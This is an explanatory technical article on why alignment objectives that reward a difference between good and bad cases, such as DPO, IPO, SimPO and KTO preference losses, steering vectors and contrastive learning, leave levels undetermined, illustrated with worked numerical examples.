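# Optimizing Contrasts Instead of Targets in AI Alignment

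## Rewarding a difference instead of a match

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of the work is choosing an objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. A developer can reward a system for coming close to a good output, or for making a good output more likely than a worse one. Developers often use comparisons like the second to train chatbots on human preferences, teach models to reason, find directions inside a network that correspond to honesty, and set up debates between AI systems before a judge. But the difference between two cases can grow in several ways, only some of which the developer intended.

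### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens get 0.5, 0.8 and 0.75 has probability 0.30. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and the ratio of two probabilities into a difference.

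*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model computes these numbers. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state, entry by entry, with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary (the token's unembedding vector) and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit, a raw score that can be any number. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the division, so even in an ordinary language model the probabilities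 depend only on the differences between logits.

Some researchers read a model's hidden states directly with a linear probe, a small classifier that computes Wh + b from a hidden state h, learned weights W and a constant b. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses linear probes to recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence. Alignment researchers train similar probes to detect true statements or deception.

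Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then further adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) using a smaller, chosen set of data. Papers on fine-tuning often call the model a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are answers. Researchers usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, to measure how much fine-tuning has changed the policy.

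### Target and contrast objectives

A target objective rewards closeness to a stated example, value or distribution. The standard case is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, training lowers the loss

−log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. The loss reaches zero when the example has all the probability. The objective has a resting point, and the example fixes where it lies.

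A contrast objective depends only on the difference between a good case and a bad case. With a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, training widens

log π(y | x) − log π(y′ | x)

This difference is the gap, though many papers call it the margin. The value of each log-probability on its own is its level. Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor shifts both levels but does not change the gap. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that most published preference losses are variations on this difference that apply different functions to its two terms. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that imitation teaches a model one specific response, while a contrastive loss teaches it what a better response looks like and what to avoid.

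*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tests both kinds of objective by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. The researchers then trained the original model to prefer three-heading answers to two-heading ones, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers relative to the reference model. The average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it at 6.1. Imitation was also imprecise, since examples with nine headings produced an average of 24.6. But no answer in the preference data had more than three headings, so the comparison favoured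 more headings without indicating 81 or any other number as a place to stop.

### Two policies with the same gap

Suppose a model gives a preferred answer probability 0.30 and a rejected answer 0.10, leaving 0.60 for all the other answers it could write. Two training runs, A and B, start from this model and produce different probabilities.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Ratio of preferred to rejected | Gap (natural log of the ratio) | Imitation loss on the preferred answer |
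|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 30 | 3.40 | 0.11 |
| Policy B | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.969 | 30 | 3.40 | 3.51 |

A developer would hope for policy A. Policy B makes the preferred answer ten times less likely than it was before training and gives almost 97% of its probability to answers that nobody compared. Both reach a ratio of 30, so a contrast objective scores them identically. Measuring the change from the reference model does not distinguish them either, because both started from the same ratio of 3. The imitation loss does distinguish them, and scores policy B much worse than the model before training.

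Whether B is a bad model depends on what fills the 97%. Those answers could be better than both answers in the data or they could be nonsense, and the gap is the same in either case. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the probability of preferred answers while the preference loss improves, and notes that it is not always a problem. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), it often happens when the two answers are similar, with both losing probability even as the gap grows, and the model coming to favour answers outside the pair.

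Both probabilities can also rise. Moving the pair to 0.60 and 0.15 would widen the ratio from 3 to 4 but make the rejected answer more likely than before, which matters a good deal if that answer is dangerous. On a dataset of summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that the two log-probabilities could rise together or fall together during training while the gap between them grew.

An anchor is an added term, bound or constraint that ties the level to something fixed. The imitation loss in the last column of the table could serve as one. A more common choice is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the penalty's role as preventing drift. If the anchor is missing or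 too weak, training can arrive at a degenerate solution, one that scores well on the objective but fails to achieve its purpose, such as an answer with 81 headings.

### Why developers use comparisons anyway

Comparisons are easier to collect than scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Some workers had to supply a number, such as the distance between two cities, while others only had to pick the larger of two. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. On city distances, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for comparisons derived from estimates. Comparing was faster and less error-prone in all seven tasks, though the error rates were close for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%, where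 an error meant that raters disagreed). But a comparison yields a single bit, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry more, so comparisons are better overall only if their noise is low enough to make up for that.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to training AI systems. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

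Developers often use language models in place of human raters, but these AI judges may not share people's skill at comparing answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) found that irrelevant features planted in an answer flipped about 35% of AI judges' pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of their absolute scores.

A comparison also requires no ideal answer. Most people can recognise a backflip, though few could demonstrate one using a simulated robot's joints. Lambert says that people and AI models also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer need not be good. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs in which weaker models had written both answers. Imitating the preferred answers cut its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while preference training on the same pairs raised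 it slightly, to 64.5. In a larger test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used far stronger models to write and grade the training answers. However, the method only worked if the preferred answers were not much worse than what the starting model already wrote.

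D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had warned about this situation in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. If the preferred answers rate 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, a model whose answers already rate 9 may get worse when training makes the 8s more likely. The results from Geng and colleagues do not refute this. A preference pair does not specify whether the preferred answer should become more likely or only lose less probability than the rejected one, and a strong model may improve more by moving away from the 6s than by moving towards the 8s.

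The last advantage is that anything the two cases share cancels out. If a strict rater gives two answers 6 and 4 and a lenient rater gives them 9 and 7, the difference is 2 both times. The difficulty of the prompt also cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt, as does the topic when two sentences differ by a single word. A contrast pair is two inputs or outputs meant to differ only in the property of interest. Anything else that differs between them is a confound, which does not cancel. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that a pair in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset is two replies to the same Reddit post, and the replies may have little else in common. To reduce such confounds, they have a stronger model revise an answer as lightly as possible, then pair the revision with the original.

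Cancellation can also remove information the developer needs. Two people may make identical comparisons, choosing the same answer to a medical question and the same joke, yet disagree about which of the two prompts matters more. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no procedure that uses only such comparisons can always select the model each person would like best.

### From recorded choices to scores

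To train on choices, developers need a rule that links them to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer y has a score r(y), and the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ is

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to predict who will win. If every player gained 500 points, the predictions would stay the same. Lambert notes that adding a constant to every answer's score likewise leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. Christiano and colleagues had to set the average reward to zero because their comparisons could not determine it.

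Developers commonly use the formula to fit a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output that produces r. They adjust the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Replacing r with log-probabilities turns the formula into a contrast objective on the language model itself. In the example above, the formula gives 0.75 before training and 0.97 for both policies A and B.

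### Five families of methods

Methods that don't ask anyone for a preference can have the same structure. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to one question. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) explains that GRPO rates each answer by how its reward compares with the rest of the group, and that learning stalls when the answers are all alike. Steering vectors use subtraction without a preference loss. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes methods that take the difference between the hidden states of one contrast pair, or average the differences over many pairs, and add the result back while the model writes. A probe may use the same kind of data to learn a direction that separates positive from negative examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering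 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this direction can separate them better than the line between the two groups' averages. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one.

| Family | Cases under comparison | Measure of the difference | What acts on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference losses | A preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt | Log-probability, often relative to the reference model | Training steps that change the model's weights |
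| Group-scored reinforcement learning | Several sampled answers to the same prompt | Reward above or below the group's average, divided by the group's spread | Training steps that make each sampled answer more or less likely |
| Steering vectors | Hidden states from the two sides of one or more contrast pairs | A difference vector at a chosen layer | Addition to the hidden states during writing, with the weights unchanged |
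| Probes | Hidden states from examples with and without a property | Position along a learned direction | A classifier that labels new hidden states |
| Debate | Two arguments for opposing answers | A judge's choice between them | Reward for the winning debater |

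## What a difference can and cannot determine

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choices, so collecting more choices cannot reveal the constant. Statisticians usually fix it by requiring the scores to add up to zero, or by setting one item's score to zero. But *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the formula, explains that one such rule is enough only if chains of comparisons connect all the items.

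### Four answers in two groups

Suppose a developer knows that answer A is three times as likely as B, that C is three times as likely as D, and that the four probabilities add up to one. At least two sets of probabilities fit:

| | A | B | C | D | A:B | C:D | A:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second solution | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 | 1/4 |

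There are infinitely many more, since A and B can share any part of the total in a 3 to 1 ratio and leave the rest to C and D. Each pair has its own free constant, and requiring the total to be one fixes only one of the two. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes the general point that when no comparison connects two groups, no amount of data can rank an item in one against an item in the other.

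To determine all four probabilities, the developer needs both a comparison between the groups and the rule that the probabilities sum to 1. If A is four times as likely as C, the probabilities must be in the proportion 12:4:3:1, and dividing by the total of 20 gives the first solution. Without the rule, 0.06, 0.02, 0.015 and 0.005 would fit equally well.

A language model's probabilities add up to one across all the answers it could write. The four answers in a dataset might account for nearly all of that total or almost none of it, which is why the two policies in the previous section could have the same gap. Preference datasets also tend to pair answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons for each prompt form a separate group.

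Even when comparisons connect two items, the connection can be weak. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat each comparison as a wire in an electrical circuit and bound the error in an estimated difference using the resistance between the two items. Suppose judges compare A with B ten times, C with D ten times, and A with C once. The resistance between A and B is 0.1, while the resistance between B and D is 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.2, mostly because of the single comparison between A and C. The part of the error bound specific to each pair grows with the square root of resistance, so it is about 3.5 times as large for B and D as for A and B.

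Some patterns of choice do not fit any set of scores. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all three gaps would have to be positive, yet they always add up to zero:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Fang and colleagues point out that four items have six pairwise probabilities, which could all vary independently, but only three independent score differences. The scores therefore cannot represent every possible set of pairwise probabilities.

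### Comparisons that always go one way

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferred answer a probability of σ(g) of winning, where g is the gap. Training on that choice usually lowers the logistic loss:

−log σ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g))

If the same answer wins every time, a larger gap g always gives a lower loss. The loss is 0.313 at a gap of 1 and 0.0067 at a gap of 5, and it never reaches zero. If the answer wins 80% of the time, a larger gap raises the loss on the other 20% of choices, and the average loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.8, which is a gap of ln 4, or 1.39.

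| Gap | Loss if the answer always wins | Average loss if it wins 80% of the time | Squared loss around a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1.007 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.000 | 81 |

So when judges disagree, the gap stops growing at a finite value. But recorded data may not show that disagreement. With one judgement per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Even with five independent judges who each have an 80% chance of choosing A, all five will choose A about a third of the time.

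With more than two items, the choices must connect the items in both directions. Ford proved in 1957, as Fang and colleagues describe, that finite best-fitting scores exist, and are unique once a rule fixes the constant, exactly when every way of splitting the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. An item that beats every opponent gets an infinite score. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that Ford's condition is also necessary and sufficient for a unique solution when the items' strengths add up to one, as the four answers' probabilities do. A report that A beat C once does not meet the condition, and the best fit would then give A and B all the probability and C and D none. The ratio of 4 in the example implies that C also won some of the time.

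A penalty on large scores guarantees a finite solution whatever the judges chose. Suppose A always beats B, and the developer adds 0.1 × (r(A)² + r(B)²) to the logistic loss. The best scores are then about 0.82 and −0.82, a gap of 1.63. Halving the penalty raises the gap to about 2.1. The penalty also fixes the overall level of the scores, because raising both by 100 would now greatly increase the loss. But the size of the gap depends on the penalty the developer chose, since without one the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

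A squared loss, (g − m)², is smallest when the gap g equals m, a value the developer chooses. It penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow, so it stops the gap from growing without limit. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two quantities, so it does not fix the level of either one.

### Why a direction needs a fixed length

Probes and steering vectors involve a direction in the space of hidden states, and here the length of a vector can grow without limit. Suppose the hidden states for an honest and a dishonest sentence differ by (3, 4), and a vector w gives the pair a separation score equal to its dot product with that difference. The score is 5 with w = (0.6, 0.8) and 50 with w = (6, 8), although both vectors point the same way and sort the sentences identically. Requiring w to have length 1 caps the score at 5, which w reaches only by pointing along the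 difference. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* uses this kind of normalisation to measure how separable a dataset is.

With several pairs, fixing the vector's length does not determine its direction. For example, if two pairs have differences (3, 0) and (0, 1), the unit vector with the largest average score is (0.95, 0.32). It points along the average difference and scores 2.85 on the first pair but only 0.32 on the second. The unit vector with the largest worst-case score, called the maximum-margin direction, is (0.32, 0.95), and it scores 0.95 on both pairs. These two vectors are about 53 degrees apart, so the direction depends heavily on which score the developer maximises.

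*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a linear classifier is trained with the logistic loss on data that some vector separates perfectly, ordinary gradient descent makes the classifier's vector grow without limit while its direction approaches the maximum-margin one. The length grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles it. The loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. In practice, the vector's length is finite because the developer stops training, and it depends on when they do.

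This runaway growth is not always harmful. Soudry and colleagues point out that which side of the boundary an example falls on depends only on the vector's direction, and that the direction can keep improving long after the classifier makes no more mistakes on the training data. Meanwhile, the loss on new data may rise, because a longer vector makes the remaining mistakes more confident. The result is specific to plain gradient descent, and other algorithms, such as the widely used Adam, can lead to a different direction.

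Noisy labels offer some protection. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) illustrates that if every possible vector misclassifies some example, lengthening any of them eventually sends the loss to infinity. But a model with enough parameters can fit the noise too. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) studied logistic regression on normally distributed features as the numbers of features and examples both grow. They proved that above a certain ratio of features to examples, with probability one, no finite optimum exists. An 80% preference therefore guarantees a finite gap only if the model cannot find some detail that separates the dissenting choices from the rest.

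### Recovering a distribution by comparing it with noise

A comparison can determine levels if one side of it is already known. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, begin with data from an unknown distribution and generate artificial samples, called noise, from a distribution whose formula they know. They then train a classifier to tell the two apart. With equal numbers of data and noise samples, the best possible classifier gives an outcome u this probability of being data:

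p_data(u) / (p_data(u) + p_noise(u))

The corresponding log-odds are the gap log p_data(u) − log p_noise(u). Since log p_noise(u) is known, adding it to the gap gives log p_data(u). Suppose the classifier gives an outcome a 75% chance of being data, and the noise distribution produces that outcome 10% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so the outcome makes up 3 × 10% = 30% of the data.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen designed noise-contrastive estimation for models that score each outcome but can't readily turn those scores into probabilities, because summing over all outcomes takes too much computation. They add an unknown constant c to every log-score and learn it along with the model's other parameters. If training only raised the scores of observed data, c would grow without limit. But noise-contrastive estimation trains a classifier to tell data from noise, and a higher c also makes the noise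 look more like data, which raises the classifier's loss. The best value of c makes the probabilities add up to one, so the method doesn't need a separate constraint to enforce this.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that the estimate approaches the true distribution as the samples grow, under four conditions:

- The noise distribution gives nonzero probability to every outcome that the data distribution can produce.
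- Some setting of the model's parameters matches the data distribution exactly.
- The objective measured on the samples approaches its expected value uniformly across all parameter settings.
- A matrix that measures how the model's log-probabilities respond to its parameters has full rank, so that near the right answer every change of parameters makes a difference.

The first condition rules out one-sided comparisons. If all the data are positive numbers and all the noise is negative, a classifier can separate them perfectly without learning which positive numbers are common. The log-odds then grow without limit, as the gap did for an answer that always won. Noise that overlaps with the data but looks very different from it is allowed in theory, but the classifier's task may then be too easy to teach the model much. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data, and as much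 of it as the computer can handle. When the two distributions are identical and the model's probabilities already add up to one, using equal numbers of noise and data samples gives twice the error variance of standard maximum-likelihood estimation. Using ten noise samples per data point reduces the error variance to 1.1 times the standard.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give similar advice for preference training in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*. They use rejected answers as samples to estimate the constant that makes probabilities add up to one, and favour those that the current model is least able to distinguish from good answers.

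Choosing what to compare an answer with also determines whether its level stays free. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive two losses for language models. The first compares several answers to a prompt x with one another, and its ideal score for an answer y is

r(x, y)/α + C(x)

where r is the reward, α is a scaling constant and C(x) can be any number, different for each prompt. The second loss takes a single answer and predicts whether it came from the ideal policy or from the reference model, whose probabilities are known. Its ideal score has the same first term, but a definite quantity replaces C(x). With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, both losses lead to the same policy, because making the probabilities add up to one absorbs C(x). Real datasets contain only a few answers per prompt, and there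 the first loss can keep improving while every answer in the dataset becomes less likely.

### Pulling together and pushing apart

Contrastive representation learning shows what happens when training uses only one side of a comparison. Its aim is to turn images or sentences into useful vectors without human labels. A developer makes two altered views of one image, for example by cropping it in different places, and trains a network called an encoder to give them similar vectors. The same training pushes apart the vectors of different images. If s⁺ is the similarity between two views of one image and s₁, s₂, … are their similarities to other images, a common loss is

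−log [ e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …) ]

Adding a constant to every similarity leaves this loss unchanged, as it did for the scores of answers. The vectors can also grow without limit. The similarity is usually a dot product, so doubling the length of every vector quadruples every similarity. Once matching views are already the most similar, the encoder can lower the loss just by lengthening its vectors. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, therefore study encoders whose vectors all have length 1, a common choice in the field. The theoretical results in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) still assume a constraint that stops the vectors from growing indefinitely.

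Wang and Isola split the loss into alignment, which measures how close matching views are, and uniformity, which measures how evenly the vectors spread over the sphere. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves that when training only reduces the distance between matching views, an encoder can reach zero loss by mapping every image to the same vector. Wang and Isola saw this collapse on STL-10, an image dataset, when they gave alignment far more weight than uniformity.

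Training only to push vectors apart fails in a different way. On a sphere, the vectors can't move apart indefinitely, but they can spread out evenly without their positions reflecting what the images contain. Wang and Isola continued training an encoder that they had first trained with a poorly chosen setting, using alignment alone, uniformity alone, or both. Training on either one alone improved that measure but worsened the other and lowered classification accuracy, while training on both raised accuracy steadily.

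Vectors can score perfectly on both measures and still be useless for classification. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) considers images whose altered views never coincide with those of any other image. Swapping the vectors of a cat image and a lorry image, along with those of all their views, then leaves the loss unchanged. Enough swaps can scatter each class across the sphere. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that a classifier using such vectors may be little more accurate than guessing, at about 1/K for K equally common classes.

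Their remedy resembles the extra comparison between A and C. Photographs of two different cars may produce nearly identical close-ups of a tyre. When training pulls each close-up towards its own photograph, it also brings the two photographs closer together. Zhang and colleagues prove that low contrastive loss leads to good classification if chains of such overlaps connect all the images in each class, provided that altering an image rarely changes its class and that there are enough other images for contrast. Stronger alterations create more overlaps, but alterations that are too strong also link images from different classes, such as cars and pens.

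Pushing vectors apart also becomes a weaker defence against collapse as the vectors become more alike. Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that the push does not grow as the encoder approaches collapse, and that it has no preferred direction once all the other images are equally similar. On STL-10, a small encoder trained with the contrastive loss reached 51.6% accuracy, and adding an explicit penalty for collapsed vectors raised this to 55.0%. They tested only at this small scale.

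It also matters where in the network a developer applies the penalty. Encoders often end in a projection head, an extra block of layers that developers use in training and then discard. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) found that penalising collapse in the head's output does not necessarily prevent partial collapse in the layers before it. The vectors from those layers, which later tasks use, can still occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Applying a penalty directly to these vectors increased the number of dimensions they occupied.

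## Preference losses that widen the gap between two answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that produced answers with 81 headings, began as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer first fits a reward model to people's choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to train the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

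### How DPO removes the reward model

For each prompt x, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the answers y that the policy writes, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove the formula, Azar and colleagues rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

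Take the earlier example, in which the preferred answer starts out three times as likely as the rejected one. Let β be 0.1, and let the preferred answer have a reward of 0.1 and the rejected answer a reward of 0. The best policy then depends on how good the other answers are:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Z | Ratio of preferred to rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
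| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | | 3 |
| Best policy if the others have reward 0 | 0.538 | 0.066 | 0.396 | 1.52 | 8.15 |
| Best policy if the others have reward 0.2 | 0.152 | 0.019 | 0.829 | 5.35 | 8.15 |

The ratio between the two answers is the same in both cases, but in the second the preferred answer becomes half as likely as before, because the model can write something better.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since the sum covers every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

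r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

For the preferred answer in the table's second row, the two terms are 0.058 and 0.042, which add up to the reward of 0.1. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* turns the usual logistic loss into the DPO loss:

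−log σ( β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] )

The loss is −log σ(β(g − g_ref)), where g is the policy's gap, log π(y | x) − log π(y′ | x), and g_ref is the reference model's gap.

In theory, cancelling Z loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio form can express every reward function up to an amount that is the same for all answers to a prompt, and such an amount doesn't change the best policy. But Z depends on how good the other answers are, so a developer who compares only the first two answers in the table cannot tell which of the two best policies is right.

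Each DPO training step pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. Both pushes act on the same network, so the preferred answer can still become less likely. They share a weight proportional to σ(−β(g − g_ref)), which is largest for pairs whose gap has fallen below the reference model's and shrinks as the gap widens. Without this weight, the model's output could degenerate. On models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF did, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and dialogue.

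### Policies A and B under the DPO loss

Before training, g equals g_ref, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whatever β is. In the earlier example, policy A gave the preferred answer a probability of 0.90 and policy B gave it 0.03. Both raised the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's from 3 to 30, so the gap grew by log 10, or 2.30. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.23) = 0.585 for both.

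RLHF could tell the two policies apart because it samples answers from the policy as it trains. Almost 97% of B's samples would be answers outside the pair, and the reward model would score them. DPO uses only the probabilities of the two answers in the dataset. RLHF's KL penalty would not count against B. If the other answers keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.39 for B and 0.80 for A.

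β also determines how far the gap has to widen. If judges prefer an answer 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when β(g − g_ref) is 1.39. To reach that point, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has to grow fourfold if β is 1, and by a factor of 4^10, or about a million, if β is 0.1.

### Four other losses

*Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).* *SLiC-HF* (2023) uses a hinge loss, max(0, δ − g), which falls to zero once the gap g reaches a chosen value δ and has no gradient beyond that point. With δ = 2, the loss in the example is 0.90 before training and zero for both A and B. A second term, −λ log π(t | x), acts as an anchor by rewarding the model for imitating a target answer t, with weight λ. If t is the preferred answer, this term makes the full loss lower for A than for B.

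Identity preference optimisation (IPO), introduced by Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, (g − g_ref − 1/(2τ))², where τ plays the role of β. With τ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the gap has increased by exactly 5. Policies A and B have each increased it by 2.30, so both have a loss of 7.3.

*Simple preference optimisation (SimPO).* DPO measures how much each answer's probability has grown relative to the reference model, so a pair can have a low loss while the rejected answer is still more likely than the preferred one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. They drop the reference model and compare these averages directly, because comparing totals would bias the model towards long, low-quality answers. If a is the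 preferred answer's average minus the rejected answer's, the loss is −log σ(βa − γ).

The constant γ is a target margin, but reaching it doesn't end the push to widen the gap. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that the push remains strong until *a* exceeds γ/β, which is 0.5 if β is 2 and γ is 1. At that point the loss is still 0.693, and it keeps falling as *a* grows. Meng and colleagues saw answers improve as they raised γ, then get worse when it was too large. They also use no KL penalty, and they credit a small learning rate and varied data with keeping the model close to where it started.

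Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also means that dividing both answers' probabilities by the same factor no longer cancels out when the answers differ in length. Moving from policy A to policy B divides both probabilities by 30. If the preferred answer has ten tokens and the rejected one has five, their average log-probabilities per token fall by 0.34 and 0.68, so the gap a between them grows by 0.34 and SimPO favours B. If the lengths are swapped, SimPO favours A.

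*Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO)* uses single answers that judges label desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. It is named after two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people perceive gains and losses relative to a reference point. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss as λ_D(1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀))) for a desirable answer and λ_U σ(β(ρ − z₀)) for an undesirable one, where ρ = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] and z₀ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model. The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for having many more examples of one kind.

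KTO distinguishes A from B because its loss levels off separately for each answer. If the preferred answer is labeled desirable and the rejected one undesirable, with both weights at 1 and β at 1, the average loss falls from 0.50 before training to 0.27 under A but only to 0.47 under B. Making a very unlikely rejected answer even less likely reduces the loss very little, so it cannot make up for the preferred answer becoming less likely. If β is 0.1, though, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line over this range, and the two losses are 0.471 and 0.472.

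*KTO* (2024) also tests training without matched pairs. KTO could still match or beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model when trained with only 10% of the desirable answers, which left one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones.

| Method | Loss | Effect of widening the gap further | Policies A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(g − g_ref)) | Always lowers the loss, by less and less | Same loss |
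| SLiC | max(0, δ − g), plus imitation of a target answer | No effect on the hinge once g reaches δ | Only the imitation term differs |
| IPO | (g − g_ref − 1/(2τ))² | Raises the loss once the gap has grown by 1/(2τ) | Same loss |
| SimPO | −log σ(βa − γ) | Always lowers the loss, by less and less | Same loss if the answers are equally long |
| KTO | A separate loss for each answer, based on ρ − z₀ | Each answer's loss levels off separately | Different, but barely so at β = 0.1 |

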